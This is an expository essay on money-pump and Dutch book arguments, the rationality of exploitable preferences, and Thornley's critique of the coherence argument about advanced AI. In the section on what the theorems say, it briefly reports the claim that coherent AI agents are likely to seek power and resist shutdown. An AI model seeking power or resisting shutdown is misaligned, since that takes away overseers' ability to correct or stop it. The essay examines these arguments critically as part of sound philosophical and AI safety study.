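# Whether exploitable preferences matter when nobody is exploiting them

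## How a money pump works and what has to happen before anyone loses

Some patterns of preference would let a clever trader take an agent's money through a series of swaps, each of which the agent accepts willingly. Does such a pattern matter if no such trader is around?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent by its own preferences, that leaves the agent worse off by those same preferences. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits the argument built on such trades to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who developed it in 1955. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue that preferences are irrational if they would let a stranger drain someone's account. Some writers on AI safety use the same trades to predict that advanced AI systems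 will avoid losses of this kind and so have orderly preferences. Both uses start from a loss that could happen, and the details of how it could happen matter.

### A cycle of three preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who drinks coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. So she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes her coffee sweet, so she prefers C to A. Each preference is reasonable enough on its own, but together they form a cycle.

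Suppose she would pay at least one cent to swap a cup for one she prefers. She starts with a one-lump cup and a dollar in change, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Cup she then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | $1.00 |
| C in exchange for A and one cent | C | $0.99 |
| B in exchange for C and one cent | B | $0.98 |
| A in exchange for B and one cent | A | $0.97 |

She now has the cup she started with and three cents less, and the trader can start again. After thirty-three rounds, she would have one cent left. She is already worse off after the second swap, when she has paid two cents and holds B though she prefers A, so the third swap looks to her like a way to fix the problem.

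Other versions of the story differ mainly in the price. In Gustafsson's opening story, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract, or $60 a round. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner pays only one penny to swap through three pizza toppings and return to the first, because two of the three swaps are free. The price greatly affects how much anyone loses but not the argument about rationality.

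A money pump works only if, among other things, the agent would pay something to satisfy each preference. Gustafsson treats this as a requirement of reason, because whoever prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. A trader could try to get around this by asking for a dollar with some minute probability, but he would need a physical way of producing events that rare. The objection is sound, but it protects only preferences weaker than the smallest payment anyone can arrange, so it doesn't protect a coffee drinker who would pay a cent.

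Her preferences also have to stay the same throughout the trading. If she came to dislike a cup that she had paid to get back, she would no longer want the third swap. One could describe her final cup as "A, when I could have kept A for free" and say that she ranks that below B. Gustafsson answers that if agents may redescribe outcomes without limit, no sequence of choices will count as irrational, because any sequence can be redescribed to fit the agent's preferences.

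Foresight can also protect her from the pump. In the table, she treats each offer as the only one she will ever get. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. If she reaches the third offer, she will take it, so accepting the second means ending with one lump and three cents less. Refusing the second leaves her with three lumps and one cent less, which she likes better. She therefore takes only the first swap, paying a cent for a cup she prefers to her original one.

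Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version and gives another, the Upfront Money Pump, that foresight does not defeat. The trader announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay one cent and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers C to A. Knowing this, she sees the second offer as a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then in effect a choice between B and A minus a cent. She prefers A to B by at least a cent, so she pays. She could have kept her cup for free by refusing all three offers, and only her own preferences stop her. If adding the same sum of money to each option doesn't change her preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until she pays more than $1,000,000 for the cup she already had.

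It matters that the trader has no private information. Anyone can lose money to someone who knows which horse has been drugged, so such a loss is not evidence about the structure of the victim's preferences. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes the bookie in these arguments as clever but no better informed than the agent.

### Dutch books, dominated strategies and expected utility

A Dutch book, the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs, is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. In an example from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on the subject, someone is 51 per cent confident that a statement is true and also 51 per cent confident that it is false. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookie who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays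 out $1 whatever happens.

Writers on both kinds of argument often speak of dominated strategies, which are courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange. She would have done better by not trading, whatever apples are worth to her relative to oranges.

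An agent is exploitable if some possible series of offers would lead it to a sure loss, whether or not anyone makes the offers. The coffee drinker, for example, is exploitable even when she is alone in her kitchen. An exploiter is a party that finds such a series, makes the offers, and gains what the agent loses.

The standard example of an agent that is not exploitable in this way is the expected-utility maximiser. Its choices fit a simple description: there is one numerical value function over outcomes, and the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of that value. If an outcome worth 10 has probability 0.3 and an outcome worth 0 has probability 0.7, the gamble is worth 3, and the agent prefers it to anything worth 2. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only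 if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The coffee drinker breaks this one.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in X's place, the odds and the other prize being equal.
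- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough. No prize is so good, and no disaster so bad, that every chance of it, however slight, outweighs everything else.

The theorem contains nothing about traders or losses, a point the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*. Money-pump arguments link breaking an axiom to losing money, and they need their own assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson believes he has compelling pumps for the first three axioms and a nearly compelling one for continuity. Thornley disputes the pump for completeness. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid it by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Their disagreement bears directly on the coherence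 argument, the claim that advanced agents will act as expected-utility maximisers because any other agent is exploitable.

### A rule that covers only present acts

Certain moral rules, like circular tastes, can make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, says a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids an agent to perform such an act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. More broadly, an act-based constraint is a rule against doing a certain kind of act oneself, even to prevent more acts of that kind. Many people hold such a rule about killing.

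Suppose an agent follows a version of the rule that covers only what it is doing at the moment. Tomorrow it will be able to kill one person to save five from being killed, and it knows it will refuse. Today, the rule does not cover tomorrow's killing, so the agent judges it only by its outcome. It prefers one person dying and five living to the reverse. So when someone offers, for one cent, a mechanism that will force the agent to kill the one person tomorrow, the agent buys it.

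The next day, the killing is a present act, so the rule forbids it. The same seller offers to release the mechanism for another cent, and the agent pays. The one person lives and the five die, as they would have if the agent had bought nothing, but the agent is two cents poorer. The agent did not prefer this result to the same result without the fees on either day. An agent that foresees the second purchase can decline the first, because it would be buying a lock that it will later pay to remove.

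The example depends on the rule having a date in it. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out a gap that leaves room for such rules. Saying that a constraint forbids each agent to kill does not settle whether an agent should kill one person now to stop itself from killing five later. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, reports that deontologists (moral theorists who accept such constraints) disagree on the question. He argues from consistency over time that an agent should commit the smaller number of violations. An agent that gave all its own killings equal weight, whatever their date, would never have bought the lock, because the lock adds a killing to its record. An agent whose rule also covered arranging its own future killings would not have bought it either.

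Having moral rules does not by itself make an agent exploitable. In the forum discussion *what money pumps exist if any for deontologists*, one reply compares a constraint to a physical inability. An agent that cannot kill, in the way that a person cannot fly, has fewer options than others but is no easier to pump, and it would have no reason to pay to be prevented from killing tomorrow. Another reply distinguishes being pumped from paying more. Someone with a rule against carrying water will pay for deliveries that other people do without, but she gets water for her money and is better off, by her own preferences, than she would be without the seller.

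The agent in the example can be money-pumped because its ranking of the same two outcomes flips overnight. The Stanford entry on dynamic choice describes a more familiar flip, in which people plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time the moment to save arrives.

### From the flaw to the loss

In none of these examples do the preferences take a cent by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is blunt about this in the case of bets: a sure loss is a loss only if the parties place the bets and settle them. The agent might never meet a clever bookie, or might meet one and refuse to bet. A bookie could even take the other side of every bet and hand the agent a sure gain. A simple formula keeps track of the steps:

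expected loss per decision = exposure rate × chance the agent goes through with the series × loss per series

The exposure rate is how often the agent meets a series of offers that could make it lose. The formula is only a way to keep track of losses, and it counts an unfinished series as no loss. It therefore understates the loss of a coffee drinker who stops after two swaps.

Suppose the coffee drinker meets her three offers, in the right order, once in every 10,000 decisions, and goes through with them one time in four. Her expected loss is 1/10,000 × 1/4 × 3 cents, or 0.000075 cents per decision, which comes to 75 cents over a million decisions. If an exploiter made her the offers at every decision, her preferences would be the same, but the exposure rate would rise to 1 and her expected loss to 0.75 cents per decision, or $7,500 over a million decisions.

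A low exposure rate does not guarantee a small expected loss, however. If the rare series were one of Gustafsson's ruinous ones and lost the agent $1,000,000 each time, the same odds of 1/10,000 and 1/4 would give an expected loss of $25 per decision. The factors can also depend on each other. A trader who has made three cents from a customer has a reason to come back, but the customer may stop trading once she notices that she is holding her original cup.

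Much of the disagreement about exploitable preferences is about what determines these factors. The encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books compares situations that differ in them. In a forced betting situation, the agent must name its odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. It may still escape a loss if constructing the book would require knowing some very complicated logical truth, or if the opponent happens to choose the side that favours the agent. In a competitive situation, both parties try to gain as much as they can, and an agent with inconsistent odds comes out ahead only if the bookie makes a mistake. If the agent also has no right to refuse bets and the bookie plays perfectly, the agent faces a book that can bankrupt it. Most decisions don't look like either forced or competitive betting.

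People also disagree about whether the flaw matters when the product is close to zero. One participant in the forum discussion of deontologists sees little to worry about, because money pumping does not seem to hurt anyone very often, even Ponzi schemes do not really work by circular preferences, and making one's preferences consistent takes effort that could go towards other dangers. This would not persuade some defenders of money-pump arguments. As a comment in another thread, *a confusion about preference orderings*, points out, they care less about actual exploitation than about the inconsistency they think its possibility reveals, which is there at any exposure rate. But someone who wants to predict which preferences agents will end up with needs either losses large enough to change the agent or a reason why a loss that has not happened would change it.

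## Whether a vulnerability that is never exploited is a defect of reason

*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) separates the classic money-pump argument into two steps: an agent with circular preferences is open to exploitation, and an agent open to exploitation cannot be rational. Philosophers have disputed both. Suppose the first step succeeds, so the coffee drinker who would pay to trade in a circle is exploitable. If she lives in a town without clever traders and will never lose a cent, it isn't obvious that she is irrational.

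Whether a vulnerability that is never exploited is a defect of reason depends on the role of the loss in the argument against exploitable preferences. On a literal reading, exploitability is bad because of the loss. On a diagnostic reading, the imagined trader only reveals an inconsistency in the agent's evaluations, which exists whether or not anyone trades.

### If the loss is what matters

In a survey of Dutch book arguments, the philosopher Alan Hájek answers the literal reading with a comparison. If you go to Venice, you might die a painful death there, which can't happen if you stay at home. Hardly anyone would cancel a trip for that reason. The decision should depend on how likely the death is and what else the trip offers. Likewise, the mere possibility of a sure loss should carry no weight with an agent unless she thinks she might meet a bookie who wants her money and will take whichever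 side of her bets suits him. Most people rightly believe that no such person lives in their neighbourhood, and an agent who does meet one can refuse to bet.

The bookie need not be cunning, as Hájek also notes. A fool or a kindly benefactor could sell someone a ruinous set of bets by accident. But accidents can also favour the agent. For example, a person might have 51 per cent confidence both in a statement and in its denial. These arguments usually assume that she will sell a bet for the same price she would pay for it. Someone could therefore buy a $1 bet on each from her for a total of $1.02, and she would pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. She would gain two cents for certain, although her confidence would be as badly arranged as before.

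The coffee drinker's preferences leave her open to a sure gain as well as a sure loss. Suppose she would pay at most two cents to swap any cup for one she prefers. Then she would take a cup she likes less if it came with three cents. A generous stranger could give her two lumps and three cents for her one-lump cup, then three lumps and three cents for that, then one lump and three cents for that. She would have her original cup and nine cents more. Whether she gains or loses depends on who makes the offers and why.

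One way to defend the literal reading is to force the agent to bet. Hájek describes a game that does this, though few agents have to play it. The Agent announces her probabilities, and the Dutchman then chooses the size and direction of every bet. She can never be sure of a profit, because he can set every stake to zero. He can guarantee her a loss exactly when her probabilities break the laws of probability.

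Even a certain loss might be the wrong sort of evidence for a defect of reason. Hájek reports an example from David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), in which a Bayesian Thought Police tortures everyone whose degrees of confidence violate probability theory. Violating probability theory would then be very imprudent, but it wouldn't follow that anything was wrong with the violators' beliefs as beliefs.

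### If the loss only displays the fault

Frank Ramsey introduced the Dutch book argument in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He wrote that if someone's state of mind broke the laws he had set out, that person's choice would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Only then did he add that a cunning better could make a book against such a person, who would lose whatever happened. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the book as an illustration of a situation that was already bad.

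Someone waiting for a parcel is offered bets that each pay $1 if they win. She values a bet that it comes on Monday at 30 cents and a bet that it comes on Tuesday at 30 cents, but she values a bet that it comes on either day at 70 cents. If a bookie sells her the third bet and buys the first two from her at those prices, she loses 10 cents whether or not the parcel comes on one of those days.

| | At the start | Parcel on Monday | Parcel on Tuesday | Parcel later |
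|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys "Monday or Tuesday" | −$0.70 | +$1 | +$1 | $0 |
| She sells "Monday" | +$0.30 | −$1 | $0 | $0 |
| She sells "Tuesday" | +$0.30 | $0 | −$1 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She loses ten cents whenever the parcel comes. The two separate bets together pay what the single bet pays in every case, so they are in effect the same bet, but she values it at 60 cents under one description and 70 cents under the other. The bookie sells it to her at her high price and buys it back at her low one. Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means evaluating the same thing in two different ways at once, when both evaluations guide one's choices. The person with 51 per cent confidence on both sides has a simpler form of the same fault, because she values two bets that together always pay one dollar at $1.02.

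On this reading, it doesn't matter that there are no bookies. Armendt replies that this objection applies only to the dramatic story, not to the situation the story illustrates. In his view, people who violate the laws of probability need not suffer for it, but the beliefs that guide their actions are flawed. He allows that the inconsistency may be minor or outweighed by other considerations, and that the person who has it need not be crazy or blameworthy.

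The diagnosis depends on the two bets and the one bet being equivalent for her. Armendt treats doubt about this as the important remaining objection, and names Frederic Schick's *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) as a prominent source of it. Adding 30 cents to 30 cents assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth separately, which isn't always true. Hájek imagines someone who needs a bus ticket that neither of two prizes would cover alone, so each bet is worth little to him by itself but the two together are worth a lot. In another of his examples, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes the bet on her mood worse. Someone who rejects the adding-up assumption can value "Monday" and "Tuesday" at 30 cents each and refuse to sell the pair for 60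 without giving the same thing two different values.

Schick also appears in the debate about money pumps, where Gustafsson credits him with the reply that foresight defeats the standard pump. Both points concern an agent who considers a deal together with the others that go with it.

Christensen (1996) objects in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* that this diagnosis puts the fault in the wrong place. Ramsey and Skyrms locate the inconsistency in how someone evaluates bets, and so in her preferences. Christensen imagines beings with beliefs about the world and no preferences. If one of them were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, even though it doesn't care about any bet. He proposes that a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair. Being two-thirds confident sanctions staking $200 against $100, even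 for a cautious person who would sensibly decline the bet. If a single set of beliefs sanctions odds that anyone could work out in advance would guarantee a loss, the beliefs are defective. Christensen doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive. It doesn't need a trader, but it helps only with Dutch books. In a money pump, the alleged fault is in the preferences themselves, and there is no separate belief to criticize.

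A double evaluation is harder to find in circular preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker compares her three cups two at a time and keeps the one she prefers. If she starts with one lump against two, she keeps one lump and then swaps it for three. If she starts with two against three, she keeps two and ends with one. If she starts with one against three, she keeps three and ends with two. The cups and her tastes stay the same, but the order of the comparisons determines what she drinks, which is close to what Ramsey called absurd. However, she never ranks any single pair of cups both ways, so her fault, if it is one, is less obvious than the fault in paying 70 cents for what she sells at 60.

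The case for calling exploitability a defect of reason is still weaker when the agent's evaluations change over time. Hájek describes a married couple, Jack and Jill, who put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Anyone can buy a bet that pays a dollar if it rains from Jack for 30 cents, sell the same bet to Jill for 40, and keep ten cents whatever the weather. The couple is certain to lose money, although neither of them has made a mistake. According to Hájek, Christensen argues that one person's evaluations at different times may differ just as innocently as those of a husband and wife.

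The agent whose rule against killing covers only present acts pays one cent for a lock and another to remove it. On Christensen's view, the two payments might show only that the agent on Monday disagrees with the agent on Tuesday. Christensen quotes Armendt's answer to the parallel argument about beliefs, which is that the target is a commitment the agent already has at the earlier time. The agent with the lock knows on Monday what it will refuse to do on Tuesday, so it can't defend the payments by saying it simply changed its mind. The coffee drinker can't use that defence either, because her tastes stay the same throughout.

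### From a possible loss to a verdict of irrationality

Gustafsson's own argument is diagnostic, although a grasping dean appears on its first page. By his definition, a money-pump argument has to show that otherwise rational agents with the preferences in question would pay for something they could have kept for free "in some possible situation", even though they knew in advance what they were facing. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

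1. In some possible situation, the agent pays for what it could have kept for free.
2. Ignorance doesn't explain the payment, because the agent knew every offer in advance.
3. Bad choices don't explain it either, because each choice was the rational one given the agent's preferences.
4. So the fault lies in the preferences.

The third step relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, so an offer the agent turned down an hour ago doesn't count. Without this principle, the agent could refuse a trade because it would complete a losing series. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences uses a policy of that kind.

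In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also replies to people who defend the agent's conduct. In the pump that works against agents with foresight, the coffee drinker pays at the first offer because she can't make her later self turn down the other two. Gustafsson grants that paying seems rational, given her preferences, but he criticizes the structure of those preferences because it is the reason she can't get the free cup.

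This also lets Gustafsson answer the objection that such situations don't arise. The agent's preferences have the same structure when no traders are around, so if that structure is irrational, it is irrational then too. The argument doesn't depend on money either. Gustafsson says that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it, so he needs the agent to lose something she cares about. He also mentions an argument without any trades, which he traces to Tullock in 1964. If the coffee drinker is offered all three cups and can take only one, she will prefer another whichever she takes. She will therefore regret her choice, which may itself be a sign of irrationality.

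"Some possible situation" is a generous standard, however. Hájek argues that a guaranteed loss isn't always a mark of irrationality, using examples like a bet that water is not H₂O. Before anyone had done the chemistry, it was reasonable to doubt that water is H₂O. But according to many philosophers, water could not have been anything else, so the bet was bound to lose. For a guaranteed loss to show irrationality, the agent must at least have been able to discover it by reasoning alone.

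He also reports a stranger case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She does better to take each piece, considered by itself, but if she takes them all, she has to leave. Her preferences are orderly, and the trouble seems to come from her circumstances. Gustafsson maintains that expected-utility maximisers with foresight avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of trade offers. If he is right, the infinite cases don't count against his own argument, but Eve's case still shows that finding one situation in which an agent does badly isn't enough to establish a defect of reason.

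Exploitability also shows a defect only if other preferences would do better. In Hájek's example, everyone who breaks a certain rule eventually dies, but so does everyone who keeps it. Circular preferences meet this condition, because someone who ranked the cups from one lump (best) to three (worst) would keep her one-lump cup in Gustafsson's situations and pay nothing. Double pricing meets it too, because a theorem shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against betting prices that obey the laws of probability. It is less certain that violating some of the other axioms is a defect. Hájek finds it plausible that violating transitivity is a kind of inconsistency, but he finds this much less plausible for continuity, which theorists impose more for mathematical convenience.

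### What it would be worth to be consistent

An agent might accept that its preferences are flawed and still ask what it would gain by fixing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this question in an essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truths should bother with systematic ethics. He once liked the money-pump answer a lot but now likes it less.

Carlsmith's main example is moral. It seems good to improve everyone's life and also add some new people whose lives are worth living. Among populations of the same size, it seems better to have more total welfare, spread more equally. Together with transitivity and some assumptions about the welfare of lizards, these principles imply that for any finite utopia there is a better world made up entirely of barely happy lizards. In a dialogue that Carlsmith bases partly on conversations with himself, someone who can't stand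 this conclusion decides to let her preferences be circular. The usual warning about money pumps doesn't trouble her much. If she sees one coming, she will pick an option and stick with it. She roughly estimates how much she would lose to the ones she doesn't see coming, and finds it small compared with accepting the lizard conclusion.

Carlsmith thinks that people who dismiss the problem in this way have a point. Strict money pumps, where someone ends up exactly where she began but poorer, seem comparatively rare in real life. A person who wants more money or influence might gain more from practising public speaking, or going for a jog, than from fixing her exploitable preferences. The expected loss is small because she will rarely meet a money pump and would lose little if she did.

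Defenders of the argument may answer that public speaking takes effort, whereas consistency takes none, since it only means not doing something strictly worse than an available alternative. Carlsmith disagrees. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays a dollar to go from A through C and B back to A. Keeping A would have gone against its preference for C over A, stopping at C against its preference for B over C, and stopping at B against its preference for A over B. These were its real preferences, and it may care about each of them more than about a dollar. The coffee drinker could probably give up one of her tastes without much pain, but the person in the dialogue would find it harder to give up a moral conviction.

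He also doubts the incentive itself. We can't tell an inconsistent agent that it will get more utility by becoming consistent, because it lacks a single utility function and could turn into any of several consistent agents with different aims. This seems right about the choice of aims, but a small incentive remains. Even without a utility function, the agent already prefers A to A minus a dollar. It therefore has some reason of its own to avoid the payment, though that reason may not be enough to decide which preference to drop.

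None of this makes circular preferences reasonable, and Carlsmith doesn't claim it does. He thinks there are strong arguments for transitivity that don't involve a money pump, and he sketches one. Someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. The first lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and the second an even chance of oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first lottery looks better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second looks better too. Carlsmith has since withdrawn his wording of the general principle behind this example, but he still offers the example as an illustration. It is a diagnosis in Ramsey's sense, because her judgement of the same two lotteries depends on how she pairs the prizes. She can still avoid the contradiction by refusing to judge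 lotteries this way, but she would then have to give up a very natural rule.

### From what reason requires to what agents will do

Thornley distinguishes the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy some axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Gustafsson argues only for the first, but the coherence argument depends on the second.

Whether reason requires a pattern of preference is a separate question from whether agents have it. A requirement of reason can hold even if everybody breaks it. Hájek notes that the rationality at issue in Dutch book arguments is an ideal for logically omniscient agents, and no human being is one. Conversely, a simple program may satisfy transitivity because an engineer wrote it to rank its options by a single score, and it would do so even if every money-pump argument were unsound.

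A prediction about future agents needs a mechanism that would make it come true. The literal reading provides a possible mechanism, since losing money can bankrupt an agent or teach it to trade differently. But this works only if somebody offers the bets, so the objections about missing bookies and refused bets apply in full. The diagnostic reading avoids those objections because its bettor is imaginary, but for the same reason it lacks this mechanism, since an imaginary bettor can't bankrupt agents or teach them anything.

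The two readings are easy to conflate. Someone might argue that circular preferences are irrational even if nobody exploits them, that advanced agents will be rational, and that they will therefore not have circular preferences. In the first premise, "irrational" means inconsistent. The second premise is plausible mainly if "rational" means good at getting what one wants, since people expect advanced systems to have that ability. An agent could be extremely good at getting what it wants and still have an inconsistency that never leaves it worse off.

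A program might plan a company's deliveries better than any human could and still have circular preferences among three colours of packing tape. It might choose a colour once a year, from whichever two are in stock, and never be offered a swap. On the diagnostic reading its preferences are flawed, but that verdict doesn't change the program. For the flaw to disappear, the program would have to detect it and act to remove it, an engineer would have to find it and think it worth fixing, or the company would have to switch to a program that happened to lack it. A tape supplier might also learn of the flaw and start charging for swaps. Any of these could happen, but how likely they are is a factual question that calling the preferences irrational doesn't answer.

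Noticing the flaw might not be enough either. The program could break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and the diagnosis doesn't favour one over the others. It could also leave the cycle alone. Armendt says that the rule against divided-mind inconsistency is independent of the advice to promote one's goals, and he allows that large rewards for being inconsistent may sometimes override it. So an agent that is very good at promoting its goals might find an inconsistency in itself, work out what it would lose by repairing it, and sensibly decide to leave it in place.

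## Thornley's case that some agents cannot be exploited even in principle, and the replies

An agent that leaves an inconsistency in its preferences can still be exploited if a trader finds the inconsistency. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023) describes agents that no trader could exploit, even though they aren't expected-utility maximisers. If he is right, even a trader who knew everything about such an agent's preferences could not lead it to a sure loss, because the agent would never complete a losing series of trades. Its expected loss would be zero even at an exposure rate of 1.

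Thornley's argument would hold even in a world full of clever traders, because he denies that the agent would lose money if they made the offers meant to exploit it. People who object only that such offers may never come concede that the agent would lose money if they did.

### What the theorems say

Thornley sets out the coherence argument like this:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
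2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Writers who use the argument often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resources and to resist shutdown. Critics had already challenged the argument in many ways, but Thornley thought none had challenged its first premise. He went through the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them states the premise.

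| Theorem | What it says | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | It doesn't mention losses |
| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | It doesn't mention losses |
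| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It doesn't mention losses or preferences |
| Dutch book results | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its beliefs break the laws of probability, or it revises them by a non-standard rule | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences alone |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

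The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what one observes. Suppose a walker scores three simple policies by how well each would turn out.

| Policy | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the good umbrella | 8 | 5 |
| Take the leaky umbrella | 6 | 5 |
| Take no umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The leaky umbrella is dominated, because the good one scores higher in the rain and the same when it is dry. Taking the good umbrella has the highest expected score if the chance of rain is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent, and taking no umbrella has the highest if the chance is lower. The leaky umbrella never has the highest expected score if there is any chance of rain. So the undominated policies are exactly the ones that maximise expected utility for some positive probabilities of rain and no rain, as the theorem says.

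But the theorem applies only once the walker has scored every outcome in the table. Any two scores can be compared, so a walker who can do this already has complete preferences. A walker who couldn't rank dry clothes against free hands, even if the clothes were slightly drier, would have no single score to enter, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume complete preferences. If the pump for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those arguments too. Thornley traces the mistaken claim about theorems to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which Thornley says overlooks both completeness and continuity.

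In mid-2024, Thornley answered a common response to his post, which was that "coherence theorems" means any theorems relevant to whether an agent is coherent. He replied that such theorems exist but can't support the first premise of the argument. This seems right, since using the term more broadly doesn't affect what the theorems prove.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the other response. As Thornley summarises it, the mistake is harmless because the Complete Class Theorem does support the premise for agents with complete and transitive preferences, so writers need only add that condition. Thornley answers that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

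Shah's side has some merit, because plain-English statements of theorems nearly always leave out some conditions, and useful results about losses are easy to prove once conditions are allowed. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap. If it would pay one cent to move from X to Y and one cent to move from Y to Z, it must demand at least two cents to move from Z back to X, or a trader could lead it around the loop at a profit. This is a real theorem about avoiding exploitation, but it assumes that the agent can compare any two things, since it has a price for every swap. That assumption is harmless for readers who already expect this of advanced agents, but the theorem gives no reason to accept it to anyone who doubts it.

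### A pump that an agent can decline

An agent with incomplete preferences has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved or worsened. Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added.

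She still has to pick something, and she might toss a coin. Thornley argues that tossing a coin doesn't make her indifferent. To find out whether she is indifferent or has a preferential gap, one has to improve an option slightly and see whether she reliably chooses it.

A gap seems to make her easy to exploit. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg without the dollar A−, and the album B. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A, and a trader offers her B for it. If she accepts, he offers her A− for B. Thornley takes this pump from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

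| Album for egg and dollar | Egg for album | What she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | (no offer) | A, the egg and a dollar |
| Accepts | Declines | B, the album |
| Accepts | Accepts | A−, the egg alone |

If she accepts both swaps, she gives away a dollar. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she lacks a preference, she will accept both one time in four. But her preferences never require her to accept either swap. In the upfront pump, by contrast, each of the coffee drinker's choices follows from her preferences.

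Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. When the trader offers the egg alone, the woman has already turned down the egg with a dollar, which she likes better, so under the policy she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so keeping the album doesn't go against her preferences. She could also have kept the egg and the dollar at the start.

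The policy never makes an agent act against her preferences if she knows what choices are coming and reasons backwards from them. Suppose she passes up A to reach a later choice between X and Y, and she prefers X to Y. The policy would make her act against this preference only if it ruled out X and left her with Y. It rules out X only if X is worse than A. Since Y is worse than X, Y would then be worse than A too, and she would have given up A for a choice between two things she likes less. If she had foreseen this, she would not have passed up A. The same reasoning works for longer series of choices.

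The proof requires the agent's strict preferences to be transitive, so it doesn't cover someone with cyclic preferences. The coffee drinker could still use the policy to defeat the upfront pump. If she refused to pay a cent and then refused to swap one lump for two, the policy would stop her from finally swapping one lump for three, because she likes three lumps less than two. She would keep her original cup and pay nothing. But she prefers three lumps to one, so she would have to act against a preference to save the cent, which the woman with the egg and the album doesn't have to do.

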